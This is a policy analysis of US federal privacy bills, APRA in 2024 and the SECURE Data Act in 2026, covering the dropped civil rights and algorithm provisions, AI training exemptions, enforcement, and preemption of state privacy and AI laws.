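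CDT also signed The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024), which 56 organizations sent to McMorris Rodgers and Pallone on June 25. The organizations asked the committee to postpone its markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, and to restore the provisions. They said the bill should not advance otherwise. They also complained that the committee had not consulted anyone affected or studied how the deletion would affect the bill's ability to address discrimination in housing, jobs, credit and health care.

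CDT turned down a bill that still contained data minimization, a registry of brokers and nearly everything Jain had requested. If CDT had considered those protections a sufficient foundation for AI governance, it could have accepted them and sought AI rules later. Its refusal suggests that it saw the civil rights provisions as an essential part of that foundation. The Lawyers' Committee used the same metaphor when it called a privacy law that ignores discrimination "a house with no foundation."

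Some of the opposition may also have been bargaining, since Givens objected to "this version" two days before members could have amended it. The new draft would also have preempted state laws that the Lawyers' Committee thought were stronger. The National Consumer Law Center (2024), which represents low-income consumers, called the draft "worse than no bill." One of its lawyers, Chi Chi Wu, had organized a letter warning that APRA could displace state laws on tenant screening. Renters in states with such laws might therefore have lost existing protection and gained little in return.

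### Why the provisions disappeared

Spokespeople for McMorris Rodgers and Pallone did not answer The Record's questions, so the reported explanations come from others. Biometric Update cited reporting in Nextgov that the committee may have removed the civil rights section to satisfy Republican objections. The encyclopedia article *American Privacy Rights Act* describes an exchange in which Democrats got narrower preemption and Republicans got the removal of civil rights protections and AI regulation. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, one of the preemption changes would have let states keep stronger protections for children and teenagers unless they conflicted with the federal law.

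Joe Jones, research director at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), also suspected "horse trading." He told The Record that Pallone, who had not clearly backed earlier versions, now appeared to support the bill. Pallone's name on H.R. 8818 shows that he was willing to introduce it without the clause. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, support from three of the four leaders of the relevant House and Senate committees would give the bill "a fighting chance." If this was the trade, it briefly improved the bill's prospects in the committee but lost it the support of the groups that had most wanted a privacy law.

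### Should a privacy law ban discrimination?

The best case for deleting the civil rights provisions starts with existing federal statutes, which already forbid discrimination in housing, employment and credit, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. Courts have spent decades working out what plaintiffs must prove under those statutes and how defendants can justify a practice that affects groups unequally.

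APRA's clause was broader because it applied to "goods or services" in general. If courts read it to cover disparate impact, a company could have violated it without meaning to treat anyone differently. For example, suppose a grocery chain's app sends discounts to frequent shoppers, and white customers receive more of them because they live closer to its stores. The chain might have faced lawsuits over this ordinary promotion, and the clause had no express defense for practices that serve a legitimate business need. A cautious company might have dropped the discount, or started collecting data on its customers' race to check for a disparate impact.

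Another argument is that AI rules belong in a separate bill. Jones warned that adding too many related ideas to a bill "can sometimes derail or delay progress," and expected the deleted language to reappear elsewhere. SIIA, a trade group for software and information companies, welcomed the removal of the civil rights, algorithm and opt-out provisions. BSA, another software trade group, agreed that rules on algorithmic discrimination "need not be part of a national privacy law," but thought the new draft missed a chance to set basic rules for high-risk AI.

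CDT answered the argument from existing law as Jain had before the Senate in 2023, saying that existing law leaves gaps in whom it covers and in what rejected applicants can find out. MacCleery (2024), in *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill*, wrote on behalf of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights group, that existing bans cover only a few key areas and are poorly enforced even there. On separating civil rights from privacy, the Leadership Conference argued in a statement quoted in IAPP's *Stakeholders consider impacts of latest APRA draft text* that it is little comfort to someone refused an opportunity to hear that "the denial happened privately."

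The worry about liability has some merit, but it is a better reason to rewrite the clause than to delete it. Congress could have added a defense for legitimate business needs or limited the clause to the consequential decisions already defined in the April draft. The worry is a weak reason to delete the assessments, since individuals could not have sued over them and they would have helped companies find problems before anyone else did. Existing civil rights law is not a substitute for the assessments, because it does not generally require companies to test their algorithms and send the results to a regulator.

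Both parties had backed such a clause before. The committee had approved the same core wording 53–2 in 2022, and the Lawyers' Committee pointed out that McMorris Rodgers's earlier privacy bill, the Control Our Data Act, had contained an anti-discrimination provision. But the clause had limits that its defenders seldom mentioned. The coalition letter cited discrimination against job applicants, although the April draft excluded most of their application data. It also cited sexual orientation and gender identity, though the Leadership Conference acknowledged two days later that earlier drafts had left both off the list of protected traits.

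### The cancelled markup

The House cancelled the committee's June 27 markup that same day, reportedly with little notice, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates*. McMorris Rodgers said she still supported the bill.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders*, took the cancellation as a response to its letter asking for a delay, but reports at the time suggested a different cause. Republican leaders had signaled that they would not let the bill advance whatever the committee decided, and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had objected to the private right of action, which remained in the June text.

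That objection was separate from the dispute over civil rights. In May, business associations had objected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FINAL APRA COALITION LETTER* (2024) to more than ten new grounds for private lawsuits, predicting that lawyers would use them to extract settlements from small businesses and charities. Most of those grounds had nothing to do with discrimination, so removing the civil rights clause did not satisfy the House leaders, and restoring it would not have either.

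The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

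## The SECURE Data Act of 2026 and the displacement of state law

After APRA expired, the House Energy and Commerce Committee set up a working group on privacy and asked for advice on a new bill. More than a year later, on April 21, 2026, Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the SECURE Data Act, H.R. 8413. He had eight cosponsors, according to U.S. Congress' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), and all of them were Republicans. The ADPPA and APRA each had sponsors from both parties.

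### What CDT still wanted

CDT's April 7, 2025 response to the working group's request is a convenient standard for judging the bill. CDT (2025) described data minimization and purpose limitation as the foundation of a privacy framework. It also asked for the civil rights protections, algorithm assessments and private right to sue that Givens had wanted in 2023, though some details were new.

CDT now said companies should be free to collect demographic data, but only to test their systems for discrimination. This addressed a problem Jain had left open. CDT also wanted assessments to state whether a system is fit for its purpose, which was in doubt for the software that scored a German-language interview as a good match. Developers would evaluate a system's design and share their findings with the companies using it, which would assess its effects. CDT noted separately that existing civil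 rights laws are hard to enforce, partly because a company and its software vendor can each deflect responsibility for a discriminatory decision.

On AI training, CDT warned that an exception for product development "could easily swallow the rule," because a company can describe almost any use of data that way. If Congress included one anyway, CDT wanted it limited to something like the product the customer had requested. But CDT accepted excluding public information from the law, so even its preferred statute would do little about much of the web scraping it criticized in the same comment.

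CDT also said that unless the federal law includes strong protections, Congress should preempt only state laws that directly conflict with it. It added that even a strong law should leave states free to legislate in some areas, including civil rights and unfair business practices.

### What the bill would let companies do

The data minimization section of H.R. 8413, reproduced in EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It*, would require a company to limit collection to what is "adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary" for each purpose it has disclosed to the consumer. Because the company sets those purposes in its own privacy policy, it could collect more data by listing more of them. The ADPPA instead based the limit on what the consumer requested.

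CDT's response came from Eric Null, who directs its privacy project, not from Givens. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) pointed out that the FTC Act already requires companies to keep the promises in their policies. In *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told a House subcommittee that every soccer league her eight-year-old joins requires a new app, and that none of the apps has a "disagree" button.

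The bill is stricter about sensitive data. Companies would need consent for it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act to Establish New Federal Privacy* (2026). But companies could include the request in their general terms of service, and Fitzgerald found no ban on designs that steer people toward "accept." The category of sensitive data is also narrow. Null told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the SECURE Data Act*, that the only health data it includes is a diagnosis.

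The exemptions matter more for AI. One covers "internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology." Null and EFF read this as an exemption for AI training, and the wording supports them, since it doesn't require any customer to have asked for the product. The appointment-booking app could use ten years of records to train its tool for spotting at-risk patients without de-identifying the records first. APRA's April draft would have required that step. The exemption is very close to the exception CDT had warned the working group about.

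Another exemption covers data that a company processes under a contract. Some jurisdictions treat privacy policies as contracts, so Null argued that a company could escape the privacy law by writing a privacy policy. A court might well reject a reading that makes the statute ineffective, but a company could still argue for it based on the wording.

### Discrimination and automated decisions

On civil rights, the bill restates that already illegal discrimination remains illegal. Null called this "a woefully inadequate punt," partly because it comes while the Trump administration is trying to remove disparate impact as a way to prove discrimination under federal law. The clause only refers to existing law, so any weakening of that law also weakens the clause.

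The bill does contain one AI provision that the ADPPA and the final version of APRA lacked. It would let people opt out of profiling that a company uses to make a decision with "a legal or similarly significant effect" on them. On its face, this would help the renter with a low screening score or someone whose loan application a model rejects.

The bill's exclusions mean the opt-out would do little in employment, lending or tenant screening, the areas Givens had singled out in 2023. Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* lists credit-reporting data among the exclusions, which probably removes many tenant-screening reports. The bill also broadly exempts financial institutions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, although a companion bill would update the financial privacy law. The law firm Wiley's *SECURE Act*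 explains that the bill does not protect people acting "in a commercial or employment context," so job applicants would probably be left out again.

H.R. 8413 does not require impact assessments. Null noted that even Kentucky's privacy law, the bill's main model, requires them, and by Fitzgerald's count, 19 of the 22 state privacy laws require companies to weigh the benefits and harms of their data processing. Without these assessments, the bill would not give Congress the information that Jain had expected to improve later AI rules.

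### Enforcement

The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and individuals could not sue. Before acting, an enforcer would have to notify the company and give it 45 days to fix the violation. Fitzgerald applied this requirement to Texas's lawsuit against Allstate, which the state accuses of secretly collecting and selling location data. Under the bill, a company in that position could stop within 45 days and pay no penalty for what it had already done.

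Null conceded that a weak law can still achieve something if it is enforced well. Texas's privacy law is weak, but a motivated and well-funded attorney general has made the state one of the country's leading privacy enforcers. H.R. 8413 would give every attorney general a privacy statute to enforce, including those in states without one. It would also send them to federal court, where Null thought they would be less comfortable, and make them wait out the 45 days.

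### How far preemption would reach

States could not adopt or enforce any law that "relates to the provisions of" the Act. Null told Hendrix that this wording is one step short of field preemption, the broadest kind, which reserves an entire subject for Congress. The narrowest kind, conflict preemption, displaces a state law only when a company cannot obey both it and the federal law. The Supreme Court has called wording like the Act's "deliberately expansive," according to a Congressional Research Service report that Fitzgerald cited.

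The bill may therefore stop states from regulating any subject it mentions. It classes biometric data as sensitive, which puts the Illinois and Texas biometric privacy laws at risk. Its sentence on discrimination could displace state civil rights laws, which Null expects to provide most of the protection while federal enforcement is weak. By the same reasoning, the opt-out from profiling could displace state rules on automated decisions, even rules that require testing or human review. EPIC lists state AI accountability laws among the threatened statutes, and Null added California's law on disclosing AI training data.

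Null's warning that the bill could override every state civil rights law describes its broadest possible effect. In 1995 the Supreme Court declined to read the phrase "relate to" literally in the federal law on employee benefits, because almost anything relates to anything else. A state ban on housing discrimination that never mentions data would have a good chance of surviving. A state rule on algorithms that score tenants would be much more likely to be overridden, because it regulates the same use of data as the federal opt-out.

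### The case for one national standard

The bill's supporters made their case at a subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Fitzgerald testified alongside two business representatives and a former Texas privacy enforcer. Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, said the country was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate, according to Prokerala's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences among state laws. Kate Goodloe of BSA said companies should handle people's data responsibly "no matter where they live," which is the hardest point for privacy groups to dismiss.

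The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* added that more than 2,500 state lawmakers of both parties had supported this approach to privacy. Fitzgerald replied that the votes reflected lobbying. By her account, technology companies drafted an early version of the model, which failed in Washington State in 2019. A lobbyist then took a similar bill to a Virginia legislator, it passed in 2021, and industry groups promoted it in other states. That history makes the number of votes weaker evidence that the laws are good, though it doesn't prove they are bad.

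Complying with many state privacy laws is costly, but companies seem to be coping. At a 2025 conference, OpenAI's Ben Rossen called the patchwork of privacy laws "not ideal" but "manageable" because the laws share concepts, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*. He was much more worried about states passing divergent rules for the most advanced AI models. His remarks suggest that industry needs a single standard more for AI than for privacy.

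The hearing has not led to a vote. As of late August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee, and there was no sign of a markup by early December. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its prospects after January look poor because Democrats won sweeping victories in the November midterms, which Hendrix (2026) noted in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* when introducing a discussion with Givens and two other advocates.

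### Direct attempts to block state AI laws

Other federal efforts have openly targeted state AI laws. In May 2025, House Republicans added to a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. A later Senate version tied the ban to broadband funding, but the Senate removed the ban on July 1 (Hung 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*). On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI (Hendrix 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

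Congress returned to preemption the day after the privacy hearing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and cosponsor of H.R. 8413, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws.

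Givens spoke against the ten-year ban while it was still before Congress. At the same conference as Rossen, she called it a "free pass" and backed the state legislators who were resisting it. IAPP quoted her as saying "You can't deny the rights of different jurisdictions" to protect their citizens if people at the federal level aren't doing so. She objected to blocking the states while Congress did nothing, which leaves room for preemption by a federal law that provides that protection. CDT had taken much the same position in its April comment.

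The ban also showed that preempting state AI laws could affect state privacy laws. Steve Elkins, who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought the ban would probably have suspended that law's rules on profiling, even though they don't contain the words "artificial intelligence". He argued that no court could find a clear line between AI and older statistical methods of predicting what people will do. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator, doubted that the ban would reach existing privacy laws. If Elkins is right, Congress cannot easily preempt state law on either AI or privacy without affecting the other.

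### Weak state laws and a weak federal one

CDT's defense of state law can seem odd given its low opinion of most state laws. In April 2025 CDT said that many of them merely endorse notice and consent and produce longer policies and more pop-ups. Null had earlier published "States Are Letting Us Down on Privacy." H.R. 8413 copies the laws he criticized, so replacing them with it might seem to do little harm.

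But preemption would remove good state laws as well as bad ones, and it would keep states from improving the bad ones. EPIC and another advocacy group gave Virginia's law an F, yet Virginia is now one of four states that ban the sale of at least some sensitive data. In his article on the federal bill, Null included Virginia among the states that Congress should leave free to go further.

EPIC goes further than CDT. Fitzgerald argued that weak rules combined with broad preemption are "worse than having no federal data privacy law at all," because they take away existing rights and prevent states from granting new ones. EPIC had accepted preemption in the ADPPA and APRA in exchange for rules that were mostly stronger than the states'. The SECURE Data Act would preempt more state law than those bills and set weaker rules.

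This argument is convincing for people in Maryland or California, but less so for people in the 28 states without a comprehensive law. They would gain the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, but would lose the chance of a better law from their own legislature and perhaps some narrower protections they already have. How bad that trade is depends on whether those states would otherwise pass their own laws. Null told Hendrix he had some hope that they would, since Maine had come close to passing a good law and Massachusetts was working on one.

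Congress could avoid the problem by passing the same weak rules as a floor that states could exceed. Fitzgerald listed eight federal privacy and consumer laws that work this way, and said that no wave of state legislation had followed. A floor would remove most of EPIC's reason for calling the bill worse than nothing, but also much of the Chamber's reason for supporting it.

### Maryland's rule

Maryland's privacy law comes closest to a working test of the minimization rule that Givens wants. It borrows the ADPPA's wording, tying collection to what the consumer requested and holding sensitive data to a "strictly necessary" standard. It also bans the sale of sensitive data.

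The best evidence so far for Maryland's approach comes from Connecticut, which has a rule much like the one in H.R. 8413. Connecticut's attorney general, who enforces that rule, called it an "exploitable standard" in a report on his office's work in 2024. He said it lets businesses collect data they don't need as long as they disclose it, and he recommended that Connecticut adopt Maryland's approach.

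That enforcer's judgment is about the weaker rule and doesn't show that the stronger one works. Maryland's law took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing only from April 2026, so there has been little time for results. CDT and EPIC both praise its text, but neither cites a company that has collected less data because of it. The law's effect on AI is also unclear. If the appointment-booking app operated in Maryland, its records would probably count as sensitive health data, and the company would have to show that training a new model on them was strictly necessary to a service its patients had requested, unless one of the law's exceptions applied. A ruling on those facts would show whether data minimization can restrain AI training, but H.R. 8413 would probably displace the law before anyone could bring such a case.
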